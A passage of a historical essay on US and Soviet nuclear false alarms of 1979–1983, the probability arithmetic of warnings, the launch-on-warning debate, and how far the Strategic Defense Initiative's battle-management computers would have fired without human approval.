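| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Borning writes that officers cancelled the alert after 3 minutes and 12 seconds. Pentagon spokesmen also said three minutes at the time, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US computer goof alerts planes for Soviet 'attack'*. Hart and Goldwater, whom Borning names as his principal source, give no such figure in their published report. If Brown's memorandum is right, the whole episode lasted longer, and the three minutes may measure one stage of the response.

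Everyone at the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater say the duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the procedures for such a conference included getting command aircraft into the air. Pacific Command's plane left Hawaii after NORAD had judged the warning false and stayed up for several hours.

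NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration, hoping to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, when the displays showed 2,000 missiles at SAC, 6 at the Pentagon and 2,020 at the Maryland post. A program installed to catch the error did not catch it. SAC's crews started their engines again, even though NORAD was known to be looking for a fault that produced this kind of display. NORAD formally reported no confidence in the warning after about three and a half minutes, but SAC did not end its alert until minute 17. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists a threat assessment conference that day, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written on the day of the alarm, says that the response stayed below that level.

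Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip, which they said had put twos in place of zeros. That does not explain some of the numbers, because replacing zeros with twos cannot produce 9,000 or 6. Brown later told President Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again.

The former CIA director Robert Gates wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that the Soviets had launched about 250 missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to 9 November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour much better.

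### Why the officers disbelieved their screens

Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why the command posts rejected the June warnings. The sensors had detected no missiles. The numbers on the screens did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce. The numbers also differed from one command post to another.

The first check depended on the network's layout. Infrared satellites and the coastal radars that watched for submarine missiles sent their data straight to all four main command posts, so SAC's officers had a second display whose data did not pass through NORAD's minicomputer. The BMEWS radars, which watched for ICBMs, reported only to NORAD. To check the 2,020 ICBMs, SAC's officers therefore had satellite data showing no launches and NORAD's assurance, but no radar display of their own. The other two checks depended on people knowing what an attack should look like and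 being able to talk to colleagues elsewhere.

The bomber crews still started their engines, because SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert them on any indication of attack. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, explained to the president that bombers waiting on runways could survive only if their crews reacted to every warning, however unlikely it later proved. In the 1950s and 1960s, SAC had kept some armed bombers in the air, where missiles could not catch them. The order to start engines was easy to reverse, and Hart and Goldwater considered it prudent.

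After the June alarms, SAC's duty officers were required under most conditions to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. The command posts also kept a voice line open at all times so any post could quickly tell the others that a display was false.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had in no way come close to nuclear war, and that the system as a whole had worked because people corrected the machine. Borning agreed that war had not been close. GAO wrote that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis", but offered little evidence. In material for answering the public, Brown said there was no chance of an irretrievable step, but in his private memorandum he called the situation "very serious" and said his confidence in the computers had fallen further.

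The political scientist Scott Sagan was less reassured. He argued that officials blamed a cheap chip or a careless operator when the problem was the design of the command system and organisations that were slow to learn. A false alarm might also have been harder to dismiss if it had coincided with a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. In March 1980, four missiles fired from a submarine during Soviet training led to a threat assessment conference because one appeared to be on a path that could reach the United States.

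Hart and Goldwater also worried that officers busy tracing stray data might have missed a real attack that followed it. Brown did not want people to become so used to false alarms that they ignored a true one. The senators recommended separating the job of deciding whether the country was under attack from the job of responding.

### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

Soviet warning systems suffered similar failures, although Borning wrote in 1987 that he had been unable to find out whether they did. On 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, a new Soviet satellite system signalled the launch of one American ICBM, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the control centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds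 had triggered it.

A senior Soviet commander confirmed the outline of the incident in the 1990s. Accounts of Petrov's thinking during it come almost entirely from interviews he gave years later. He said that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He also said he was far from certain and decided partly on a gut feeling.

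Petrov had less evidence to judge by than the American officers had in 1980. The error arose in the sensor itself, so he could not detect it, as they had, by comparing a corrupted message with a correct satellite display. The radars could not have seen real missiles so early in their flight, so the lack of radar detections was at first only weak evidence of a false alarm. His best argument was strategic, and it was fallible because a small first salvo aimed at Moscow's command posts would have been a sensible way to begin a surprise attack.

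Petrov had no authority to launch. His superiors would have made that decision, and they could have waited for radar confirmation. It is not known whether they would have waited if he had reported a real attack during that very tense autumn. The evidence therefore does not establish the popular claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war.

### How much one alarm proves

Officers in both countries were right to start from the assumption that an attack was unlikely. The reason is a matter of arithmetic. Let p be the chance that an attack begins in a given period, before anyone looks at a sensor. Let d be the chance that the warning system raises an alarm if there is an attack, and f the chance that it raises one if there is not. Once an alarm has sounded, the chance that the attack is real is

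P = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose that in each half-hour the chance of an attack (p) is one in a million, the chance that the system would detect an attack (d) is 99 per cent, and the chance of a false alarm when there is no attack (f) is one in a thousand. With these invented numbers, there would be about 18 false alarms a year and a yearly chance of attack of just under 2 per cent.

| Situation (invented numbers) | Chance that the attack is real |
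|---|---|
| Calm, one alarm | 0.1% |
| Calm, alarms from two independent sensors | 49% |
| Crisis (p = one in a thousand), one alarm | 50% |
| Crisis, alarms from two independent sensors | 99.9% |
| Crisis, one alarm, second sensor working but silent | 1% |

In calm times, even if a warning system detected 99 per cent of attacks and gave a false alarm in only one period in a thousand, 999 of every 1,000 of its alarms would be false, because periods without an attack vastly outnumber periods with one. If a second, equally accurate sensor also gave an alarm, the chance of a real attack would rise to 49 per cent, provided the two sensors' errors were independent. If a tenth of the first sensor's false alarms also appeared on the second, for instance because both ran through the same computer, the chance would be only 1 per cent.

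The same alarm is far more worrying in a crisis. If p is one in a thousand, a single warning from the same sensor is as likely to be true as false. That is a reasonable conclusion if the danger of attack really has risen a thousandfold. But leaders have no record of nuclear wars from which to estimate p, and a frightened government may put it too high. A crisis may also raise f, as more aircraft fly, more missiles move and operators make more mistakes. If f rises tenfold to one in a hundred, the probability that the warning is true falls from 50 per cent to 9 per cent.

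Waiting for a second sensor is especially valuable in a crisis. If that sensor is working and detects nothing, the chance that an attack is under way falls from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. Launch on warning leaves little time to wait for the second sensor.

In practice, officers assessed warnings in stages. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine missile display conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980, and another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America. Only four events led to a threat assessment conference, and none was an attack. Officers therefore screened out most events at the lower levels, where they could consider the number of missiles, their direction and the state of the world. The formula reduces all of this to two probabilities.

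### From the weapons to the command systems

Public debate about nuclear strategy had mostly been about the number, accuracy and survival of weapons. In the early 1980s, Desmond Ball, John Steinbruner, Paul Bracken and Bruce Blair shifted attention to the systems that controlled those weapons.

Ball, an Australian strategist, asked in a 1981 study whether nuclear war could be controlled. American plans for limited strikes assumed that both governments would keep their sensors, communications and ability to bargain after the first explosions. He argued that these were much more fragile than the weapons, so a war would soon become a series of uncoordinated strikes. Ashton Carter made a similar point by comparing nuclear strategists with chess players, who can see every piece and make exactly the move they intend. He also asked who would be left to agree to stop if the United States attacked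 the Soviet leadership, as American commanders had suggested.

Steinbruner, at the Brookings Institution, concentrated on decapitation, an attack on leaders and command posts that leaves the forces without orders. He argued that fewer than 100 well-aimed warheads might destroy central control of the American forces, which had thousands of warheads. Adding missiles would do little to fix this weakness. Since 1961 the Air Force had kept a plane in the air at all times with a general on board, ready to take over command. The plane gave the Air Force some protection but could not protect the president. The command system received only about a tenth of the money spent on strategic forces.

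Bracken worried about how two command systems that monitored each other would behave in a crisis. Each side would send out aircraft and submarines, hand out codes and loosen safeguards so that it could still respond after an attack. The other side would see some of this and take similar steps. He thought that by then the president's role would be less to order a launch than to prevent the many others who could launch weapons from doing so.

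Engineers call a system tightly coupled when an event in one part quickly forces reactions in others, with little room for correction. Borning applied the idea to American and Soviet forces as a single system. On 3 June 1980, one faulty chip led about 100 B-52 crews to start their engines, missile crews to go on higher alert and a command plane to take off. Soviet intelligence might have noticed these preparations. An assistant defense secretary said "I'm going to duck that question" when a reporter asked about the danger of escalating responses.

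A simple model shows why the strength of the reaction matters. Suppose each step one side takes to raise its alert causes the other to take g steps on average. One mistaken step then leads to an average of 1 + g + g² + … steps in all, which equals 1/(1 − g) if g is less than 1. If g is 0.5, the total is 2 steps, and if g is 0.9, it is 10. If g is 1 or more, the total grows without limit unless one side deliberately stops responding.

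The Pentagon detected no rise in Soviet readiness after the June alarm, so g was close to zero that night. This supports Borning's view that the combined system could absorb a few errors in calm times. His fear that it would behave differently in a crisis is harder to test. He cites the mobilisations of 1914, when each power's preparations prompted the next power's. He also notes that, as far as outsiders knew, the two nuclear command systems had never been on high alert at the same time, so nobody could claim to have tested how they would interact in a crisis.

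### The case for launching on warning, and the case against

Fear of decapitation and of more accurate Soviet missiles made launch on warning attractive. In 1983 the Reagan administration proposed putting its new MX missile in existing Minuteman silos. General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told senators that the missiles would be vulnerable "only if we ride out the attack." They would not say whether the United States was moving towards a strategy of launching under attack. General Ellis of SAC had already defended the option with the usual argument that an enemy could not rule it out.

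Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the government on weapons, worked out how launch on warning might be made safer. He proposed activating it only if American submarines became vulnerable. If several infrared satellites then reported a massive attack, the United States would launch about 50 Minuteman III missiles with unarmed warheads, which a coded command would arm in flight. Planners would have settled the response beforehand, so the president or a successor would only have to judge whether a massive attack was in progress. Garwin also considered missiles that would fly armed unless a command disarmed them, and missiles that nobody could disarm.

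Launching only 50 missiles would keep most of the force in its silos if the warning was false, and withholding the arming command would prevent nuclear explosions. Garwin also calculated the risk that noise might match a launch code by chance. There are 10²⁰ possible 20-digit codes. If missiles received 1,000 random signals every minute, or about 530 million a year, the chance of a match would be roughly one in 190 billion a year.

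Borning accepted the calculation but thought it misleading, because a random code was one of the least likely failures. A false satellite report of an attack could lead people to send the correct code. Garwin's scheme would have dropped the requirement for radar confirmation and relied on infrared satellites alone. Soviet officers would see 50 missiles coming, with no way of knowing that the warheads were unarmed, and might launch in response.

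The last objection seems the most serious. Disarming a warhead prevents an explosion, but it does not reassure a government that has to decide how to respond before the missile arrives. The satellites' errors seem less serious because more satellites and better sensors could reduce them.

Supporters could answer that the option would probably be active only during a crisis, when an attack was more plausible. Borning replied that supporters who argued this were admitting that they distrusted the warning system, yet would rely on it when caution mattered most. Both points follow from the arithmetic above, because a crisis raises both the chance that an alarm is true and the chance that people will believe a false one.

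Blair doubted that launch on warning was merely an option. He testified to Congress that American forces were "operationally geared for launch on warning", whatever the declared policy, because commanders had little confidence that the system could absorb an attack and still retaliate. He said the warning system tolerated faults fairly well, but not well enough to justify relying on launch on warning. Official accounts, including the later one by Chambers and colleagues, say that the United States has kept the option without depending on it. Both positions could be true in principle, since a government can refuse as a matter of policy to rely on a prompt launch and still find, if its command posts are about to be destroyed, that it trusts no other response.

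Clifford Johnson, a computer professional in California, sued the secretary of defense, claiming that operating a launch-on-warning capability took away Congress's power to declare war. He also claimed that it unlawfully delegated the president's powers to subordinates, because the warning times were too short for the president to decide anything. The courts dismissed the case as a political question, one that the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president, so no judge ruled on whether the delegation he described existed or would have been lawful.

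Borning thought the pressure to launch early came from keeping missiles and command posts at fixed, known places and then treating their vulnerability as urgent. Garwin's scheme allowed little delay before retaliation, whereas Blair, in *Strategic command and control*, proposed a long-term goal of withholding retaliation for at least 24 hours. A president who meant to wait a day would have no reason to act on a satellite report, since by then explosions, or their absence, would have shown whether it was true.

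Waiting 24 hours would probably mean losing most of the ICBMs and relying on submarines. It would also require leaders and communications to survive a day of nuclear war, when even the airborne command posts would need refuelling or somewhere to land. The delay might also encourage a Soviet attack if the Soviet government believed it could use those hours to finish destroying the command system. Blair therefore wanted nearer-term improvements that would keep the system from collapsing under a first strike and allow prompt retaliation. The 24-hour delay would follow once the system could survive that long.

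## What SDI battle management would decide by machine, 1983 to 1988

The missile defence that the Reagan administration planned would have had to open fire within minutes of the first Soviet launch. President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) on 23 March 1983 and, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, made it a top priority after his re-election in November 1984. The planned system would intercept Soviet missiles at every stage of their flight, partly with weapons in orbit. SDI was a research programme run by a Pentagon office, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), and was meant to give a later president and Congress the knowledge to decide in the early 1990s whether to build anything. Congress appropriated $20.2 billion for it in seven years, Time reported. The United States never built the system, so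 the evidence about how it would have worked in an attack comes from designs and from studies of those designs.

Two of the studies deal closely with what computers would have decided. SDIO appointed the Eastport Study Group, a panel of computer specialists from industry, government and universities, which set out its conclusions in *Summer Study 1985* (1985). The other study, *System Integration and Battle Management*, follows an imaginary battle from the first alert to the last interception. It is a chapter of a 1988 report by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency that worked for Congress.

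### From detecting a launch to firing again

A defence can attack an ICBM in four phases of its flight. In the boost phase, the missile is hot, large and fragile. In the post-boost phase, a small vehicle called a bus releases the warheads and decoys one at a time. In the midcourse phase, these coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. In the terminal phase, which may last only 40 seconds, they re-enter the atmosphere.

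A missile's bus carried about ten warheads, so one hit during the boost phase could replace ten later hits and would also remove the decoys. But a weapon can reach a missile that early only if it is already close by. The designers therefore proposed satellites carrying small rockets, called space-based interceptors, that would destroy a missile by colliding with it. Ground-launched interceptors would attack whatever got through.

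Battle management was the computing that would have made these sensors and weapons work together as a defence. The table simplifies the list of functions in OTA's chapter, which uses hypothetical examples.

| Function | What the computers would work out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Whether a heat source is a missile launch | An infrared satellite registers exhaust plumes |
| Track | Where each object is going, and whether two sensors have found the same one | Computers compare data from two satellites and give matching objects the same number |
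| Discriminate | Which objects are warheads and which are decoys or debris | Sensors measure how far the bus recoils as it releases each object |
| Authorise firing | Whether the launches amount to an attack | After three ICBM launches within a minute, the fourth triggers the interceptors |
| Assign weapons | Which interceptor should attack which target | Interceptors 7888 and 7930 go to booster 754 |
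| Fire and guide | When to launch, and how to correct the interceptor's course | Computers send the interceptor updates until it can home in by itself |
| Assess and repeat | Which targets are left | Computers delete a destroyed booster from the list and pass the survivors' tracks to the next phase |

OTA gives a simple version of the detection rule. A satellite scans the Soviet Union region by region, and a program records every source of radiation above a set brightness. If a source appears in the same region on three scans in a row, the program counts it as a launch. Engineers could easily check such a rule, but it would also count any innocent source that met the conditions, much as the warning system at Thule mistook the moon for an attack in 1960. Sunlight on high clouds, which set off the false alarm from Soviet satellites in 1983, could well last for three scans.

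Computers would have to do all the tracking and aiming. An interceptor flying at 8 kilometres a second needs 250 seconds to cover 2,000 kilometres, and a warhead travels 1,750 kilometres in that time. The computer would have to aim at where the warhead will be and keep correcting the aim. Even a laser would have to be aimed slightly ahead, because a warhead moves about 91 metres between the last sensor reading and the arrival of the beam.

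Discrimination involves more judgment. OTA expected that a midcourse defence might have to account for a million objects, including hundreds of thousands of decoys and thousands of warheads. Labelling an object a decoy in effect means letting it through. If there were 5,000 warheads and 300,000 decoys, a program that mislabelled 1 per cent of each would ignore 50 warheads and send interceptors after 3,000 decoys. Designers could reduce the number of warheads ignored by having the program treat doubtful objects as warheads, but this would use up interceptors faster. Somebody would have to choose the balance before the war, knowing little about what Soviet decoys looked like.

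Assigning weapons also involves a political choice. The Eastport Study Group wanted the highest level of the system to set priorities among midcourse targets, so that no area would face more warheads than its terminal defences could handle. Such a program also determines which places get the most protection. People would have written its priorities, but nobody could have reconsidered during a battle whether a missile field should come before a city.

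### Why the boost phase leaves no time to ask

The fourth ICBM example is the clearest case of a machine taking a decision that people would otherwise take. According to OTA, the computers would fire at the direction of higher authority if it was available, and on advance authorisation if it was not.

To hit a missile before its engines stop, an interceptor must leave its satellite no later than

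L = T − x/v

where L is measured in seconds from the missile's launch, T is the length of the boost phase, x the distance the interceptor has to fly and v its speed. The table takes v as 8 kilometres a second and assumes that a satellite detects the missile after 60 seconds, as in Blair's timeline. It shows how many seconds are then left for deciding to fire.

| Distance to target | Interceptor's flight time | Time to decide, 300-second boost phase | Time to decide, 180-second boost phase |
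|---|---|---|---|
| 400 km | 50 seconds | 190 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 800 km | 100 seconds | 140 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 1,600 km | 200 seconds | 40 seconds | None |

The boost times are assumptions, and the results are too favourable to the defence because they leave out the time an interceptor needs to accelerate and a computer needs to establish a track. In Blair's account, the warning crews report their first level of confidence 180 seconds after detection, and staff begin trying to reach the president only after that. In five of the six cases, the last useful moment to fire passes before the crews report, and in the sixth it comes ten seconds after they do.

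The Soviet Union could have shortened the time further by building rockets that burned out sooner. OTA thought such rockets might leave less than 60 seconds to detect, track, aim and fire at the first boosters to clear the atmosphere.

A government that wanted to attack missiles in their boost phase would therefore have had to authorize either software or an officer watching a display to fire, and to do so in advance. An officer with two minutes could perhaps ask a question or notice something absurd, but one with 20 seconds could do little except accept the computer's description of events. The president could keep the decision only by letting the boosters burn out and trying to intercept the warheads among their decoys afterwards, when each missile let through would have released about ten warheads.

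In 1984 senators reportedly asked administration officials whether anyone had told the president that he was out of the decision. The exact wording is uncertain because the story circulates mainly through press accounts. The question was fair if it referred to firing interceptors in the boost phase. The president would still have had the minutes in Blair's timeline to decide whether to retaliate.

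### Where people could still step in

OTA found four points at which designers were considering human intervention. The most important was the move from peacetime status to alert. A system in orbit would be dormant most of the time to save fuel, with some of its parts shielded from space. As war became more likely, commanders would raise it through a series of alert levels, in which its sensors would be opened and its weapons warmed up and checked. They could spend minutes or hours on each step and use information from outside the system, such as diplomatic reports. Once someone had allowed the highest level of alert, the defence would respond automatically to whatever its sensors registered as a threat.

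This resembles Eisenhower's advance instructions for nuclear weapons, except that a program rather than a commander would determine whether the conditions had been met. Leaders would give permission because a crisis looked dangerous, before anyone had seen a launch. That permission would cover every firing until they withdrew it, even if the crisis lasted two weeks.

Even this point of control is uncertain. OTA assumed an earlier alert mainly to keep its imaginary battle simple, and it warned in a footnote that designers could not count on one. If warning failed to arrive or leaders ignored it, the system would need a way to go from peacetime to battle in seconds, too fast for any president to approve. Designers would have had to choose between a defence that a surprise attack could hit before it was activated and one that could activate itself and fire without human approval.

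The second point was the release of weapons, which people could in principle approve separately from the alert. They would have had to watch the system continuously and respond within a few minutes at most. Nobody could have approved shots one by one, since the defence might need to release hundreds or thousands of interceptors in that time. OTA judged that continual human involvement would probably weaken the defence unacceptably. It saw more room for people to approve a type of weapon when it first joined the battle, such as a particle beam held back until midcourse, though even an occasional pause might reduce performance somewhat.

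An operator might also notice that the defence was malfunctioning and order the computers to switch to a back-up algorithm, a different set of instructions for the same task. The fault would have to be obvious, such as interceptors flying in clearly wrong directions. Few existing systems allowed such a switch, because operators seldom understood a situation in time and because it is hard to write software that can change methods in the middle of a calculation. Switching might still save the defence if the enemy had found a way to deceive the main program and the operator recognised the trick, but an operator who misread the situation could turn off a program that was working.

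Finally, a commander could choose the tactics for the terminal phase after seeing how the earlier phases had gone. This choice allowed the most time of the four, since the earlier phases would last 20 to 30 minutes. The commander would pick from tactics that planners had prepared and a computer had presented, much as a president would pick from the war plan. The commander probably could not change the choice once the terminal phase began.

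For each of these interventions, the operator would need displays, controls and a secure, fast link to computers in space, all of which would add software that could fail. According to OTA, the operator would probably also need authority to release weapons without consulting anyone, because there might be no time. Having a human operator would therefore not have ensured that the president was involved. OTA concluded that a missile defence would probably "operate almost completely automatically once moved to an alert status".

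The Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships against aircraft and missiles, was a precedent. It already reacted automatically at its highest level of alert, and it had to react to some threats within 15 seconds. Aegis shows that a military service will accept automatic firing when the alternative is to lose the ship. It is a weaker precedent for a system that would watch another country's territory from orbit, because a missile launched there may not be part of an attack.

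### One shared picture or many small groups

How much the machines would decide also depended on how closely they had to work together. In 1983 James Fletcher led a study for the Defense Department, and its fifth volume, on battle management, described a model in which every sensor and weapon had all the information relevant to its task. That information came from a global track file that recorded the path of every object. The model was meant to test whether computers and communications could handle this load, and the volume included a caution that it was not a design manual.

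The Eastport Study Group judged that contractors had designed their sensors and weapons first and treated the software as an addition that would cost less than 5 per cent of the total. The panel thought this could produce a system with enough weapons in the right places and no way to control them, because software beyond a certain complexity could not be produced at any price.

The two studies classify Fletcher's model differently. The Eastport panel treated it as an example of tight central coordination. OTA describes it as a single battle manager copied onto many platforms, and compares it to loosely connected designs in which the battle managers communicate little. Both descriptions can fit, because copies that each have the complete picture hardly need to communicate, but the system depends on getting the same enormous file to all of them.

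The Eastport Study Group preferred a hierarchy modelled on a military chain of command. A few satellites within several hundred kilometres of one another would form a battle group and exchange detailed measurements, perhaps every hundredth of a second. They would send a condensed report to a higher level about once a second, and the command authority would receive a summary of the whole battle. A satellite over Siberia would not need data on every object over the Atlantic. The groups would change members as the satellites moved along their orbits.

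To see how much this independence would reduce efficiency, the panel analysed the boost phase with each weapon platform choosing its own targets from local sensor data. Platforms would sometimes shoot at the same missile and miss others altogether. In preliminary simulations, the uncoordinated defence needed only about 20 per cent more shots than a perfectly coordinated one to destroy the same number of targets. The panel thought software that engineers could test was worth the extra hardware.

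The 20 per cent figure depends on the platforms choosing their targets well. If 1,000 interceptors each picked one of 1,000 missiles at random and never missed, about 37 per cent of the missiles would escape, because the chance that no interceptor picks a given missile is (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000, or about 0.37. The platforms in the simulations must have done much better than this by using the positions of nearby missiles. The figure also covers only boost-phase shots. The panel thought midcourse coordination valuable enough to keep, but admitted that engineers would have to rely on simulations to test it.

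In a loose hierarchy, many small groups would fight on their own. The Eastport Study Group responded to the concern that this would further reduce human control by saying that designers could make permission to fire as hard to obtain for one group as for the entire system. The command authority could also arm only some of the groups to match the defence to the size of the attack, which would give a president an intermediate option between full automatic fire and none. However, many more computers would have to receive, check and store an authorisation correctly, creating more places where a release could go wrong.

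### Whether anyone could trust the software

David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned from SDIO's computing panel in 1985 and explained why in a set of essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. He argued mainly that the programmers would not know in advance exactly which targets and decoys the software had to recognise, could not test the complete system realistically without a nuclear war, and would not have time during the battle to correct the errors it revealed. People normally come to trust large programs after use and repair have made them reliable, but this one would have to perform its most important task without that history.

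In the early years of the Thule radar, officers caught the false alarms while engineers corrected the program, which supports the part of his argument about experience. An automatic defence on full alert would have removed the officers from that process.

The Eastport Study Group agreed that the software would contain errors and expected no breakthrough that would eliminate them. But it argued that a useful system could tolerate errors if designers kept it simple, divided it into independent parts and made the parts check one another. The panel said engineers could then test one battle group and infer how the whole defence would perform, much as planners estimate the performance of offensive missiles. If a type of missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about the same proportion in a war, since one missile's failure does not normally cause another's.

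The reliability of this design depends on the groups failing independently. Suppose ten groups each have a 10 per cent chance of failing in battle. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If there is also a 1 per cent chance of a programming error that all ten share, the chance of total failure is at least 1 per cent, a hundred million times higher. To reduce this risk, the panel recommended using different suppliers and different programs. It also called for research into whether separate teams of programmers tend to make the same mistakes. Even with different programs, a decoy that nobody had imagined could deceive all the groups.

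Skeptics whom OTA describes also objected that a battle group able to fight on its own would itself have to be very complex. They added that no method had yet produced a weapon system whose software worked correctly the first time it was used in battle. Some computer scientists disagreed, pointing out that engineers already relied on programs for emergencies too dangerous to stage, after checking them with simulations and partial mathematical proofs. Jacky, in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, recalls a 1985 debate on the subject at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between four prominent computer scientists.

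Overall, the 1988 report was closer to Parnas's view. It found a significant probability, meaning one large enough to take seriously, that the defence would fail catastrophically in its first real war. Catastrophic failure meant losing 90 per cent or more of the system's performance, so a defence expected to stop 8,000 warheads would stop 800 or fewer. The report based this finding on judgment and did not calculate the probability.

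Two years earlier, in a memorandum that accompanied the Eastport Study Group's report, SDIO had called battle management potentially the "long pole in the tent", the part most likely to delay the rest. It agreed with the panel that the necessary hardware and software could be developed within several years if battle management and the rest of the system were designed together. In The Christian Science Monitor's *STAR WARS. Will it work?*, people working on SDI described their job as reporting, near the end of the decade, whether the problems could be solved. That is a reasonable answer to someone who calls the task impossible without investigating it, but it does not address Parnas's doubt that any research short of a war could show that the software would work.

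Parnas's argument and the 1988 finding are mainly about a defence that fails to stop an attack. A program can be prone to that failure without being prone to firing when there is no attack, and vice versa. Recognising a warhead among a hundred decoys requires large and intricate software, but the code that withholds permission to fire could be small. The Eastport Study Group proposed checking that code constantly while it ran and, if possible, proving mathematically that it was correct. It also wanted the computers to report how uncertain their data were. A count of 600 launches, plus or minus 4, could justify activating the defence, while 600 plus or minus 400 would suggest that the sensors disagreed and that something was wrong.

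Precautions like these would have caught disagreement between sensors, as officers did in June 1980. They would have helped less with a satellite that gave consistently false readings. A proof can show that the software fires only after a fourth reported launch, but not that the four sources of heat are missiles.

### What a mistaken defensive firing would cost

The Eastport Study Group suggested that a purely defensive force might need less human control than strategic offensive forces. Its report contains one reason for this view, which is that none of the space-based weapons under consideration could damage anything on the Earth's surface. The group did not argue the view at length, and it regarded many questions of doctrine as outside its expertise.

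The logic can be written down. Let P be the chance that an alarm is true, B the benefit of firing if it is true, and C the cost of firing if it is false. Firing is worthwhile when PB is greater than (1 − P)C, or

P > C / (B + C)

Firing on weak evidence makes sense if a mistaken shot does very little harm compared with what a successful one saves. With the invented numbers used earlier for a single alarm in calm times, P is 0.1 per cent, so firing is worthwhile only if C is less than about a thousandth of B. Interceptors might meet this condition, because stopping nuclear warheads could save millions of lives. A retaliatory strike could not, because launching one by mistake would kill millions and probably provoke a real attack.

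The same reasoning explains why a machine and a careful officer might treat identical evidence in opposite ways. Petrov took a report of only five missiles as a sign of error, but under OTA's hypothetical rule, five launches close together would be more than enough for the system to fire. The rule is reasonable, since a defence should stop small attacks too, but it makes the size of C important.

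If the alarm came from sunlight on clouds, the interceptors would find nothing to hit, and the main loss would be the interceptors themselves. That loss could still be large, because a defence in orbit has a fixed stock. The Eastport Study Group calculated that with weapons of 2,000 kilometres' range, about 2.5 per cent of the force could reach missiles from a single launch site, and about 10 per cent could reach launches spread over an area of 1,000 by 2,000 kilometres. At the earlier example's rate of about 18 false alarms a year, computers that fired everything within reach each time would use up between 45 and 180 per cent of the interceptors in a year. A sensible program would fire fewer interceptors at a small attack, but no government could have left such a system on automatic throughout peacetime. An enemy might also set it off deliberately with a few cheap rockets before the real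 attack.

A real rocket can also cause a false alarm. A space launch produces a hot plume, and a program that mistook the rocket for an ICBM would send interceptors after it. They could destroy a satellite and its launcher, or kill a crew of cosmonauts. Even without a crew aboard, wreckage would fall somewhere along the flight path, possibly with unburned fuel, so the weapons could indirectly cause harm on the ground.

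A rule that treated launches as an attack only if at least four occurred within a minute would exclude a single space launch but not every exercise. It would have treated the four missiles launched in the Soviet submarine exercise of March 1980 as an attack if it had counted submarine missiles and the launches had fallen within a minute. Advance notice of launches would help if someone entered it correctly and the other government did not keep the exercise secret.

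The defence had to protect its own satellites even when no missile was flying. OTA's list of functions includes identifying rockets that climb towards those satellites and assigning interceptors to them. A rocket carrying an ordinary satellite to a nearby orbit might look much the same. The system could not wait for a fourth launch in this case, because a single rocket could destroy one of its platforms. Self-defence would therefore have been the function most likely to make the system fire at something harmless.

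Many interceptors fired downwards at a rising missile would burn up in the atmosphere if they missed, but others could remain in orbit, depending on the direction of the shot. At 8 kilometres a second, each kilogram has 32 million joules of energy, more than seven times what a kilogram of TNT releases, so one stray fragment could disable any country's satellite. The Eastport panel's reassurance covered only the weapons in space, not the ground-based interceptors, whose spent rocket stages would fall back to the surface.

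A mistake would do still more harm if the Soviet Union had deployed a similar defence. OTA expected that two such systems sharing the same space might need to react in seconds or less, and that the critical part of a battle between them could be over before people realised it was happening. If one side fired by mistake, the other side's computers would register the shot as the start of an attack on their satellites. Two automatic defences would not have had the time that people on both sides had to hold back during the false alarm of 3 June 1980. The satellites they destroyed might have included those each government relied on for warning of a nuclear attack.

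## How SDI would have shared sensors and command centres with the offensive forces

The satellites that supplied SDI's computers with targeting data would also have alerted the president to a Soviet attack. It would have made little sense to pay for separate sensors to detect the same launches for the defence and for the people deciding on retaliation. The Eastport Study Group expected SDI's sensors, when they first entered service, to serve "both offensive and defensive actions". The panel added that using them for warning did not imply an automatic response and could give people more time to decide.

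The sensors would also have been useful earlier than the weapons. Weapon satellites in low orbits keep moving around the Earth, and the panel thought an incomplete set would provide practically no boost-phase coverage, while a few sensors in high orbits could warn of an attack. In the first years of deployment, SDI's satellites might therefore have been more useful to the commanders of the offensive forces than to the defence.

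### One satellite for warning and for aiming

The main shared component was the Boost Surveillance and Tracking System (BSTS), a planned infrared satellite. According to the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1987), BSTS would provide attack warning and assessment, and would send track files to the president, the defense secretary and the computers managing the battle. The Defense Support Program's satellites already provided warning, so BSTS would in effect have been their successor. The older satellites only had to establish that missiles were flying and roughly where they were going, whereas BSTS would also have needed to supply tracks good enough to launch an interceptor toward its target.

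A second group of infrared satellites, the Space Surveillance and Tracking System, would take over the tracks after burnout and follow the warheads and decoys through space. It would also warn of attacks on satellites. Towards the end of the flight, an infrared sensor on an aircraft would pass its tracks to a ground radar. Each stage would start from what the previous stage had reported. This would save time in a battle, but a later sensor's observations would not be entirely independent of earlier ones.

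Warning and missile defence also make different demands on a satellite. A warning satellite has to watch all the time, but in OTA's account, commanders would fully open sensors such as BSTS only as war became more likely. Designers could have kept part of BSTS working in peacetime, but the defence's computers would then have received launch reports continuously. Only the alert level and the rules for releasing weapons would have kept them from acting on a false report.

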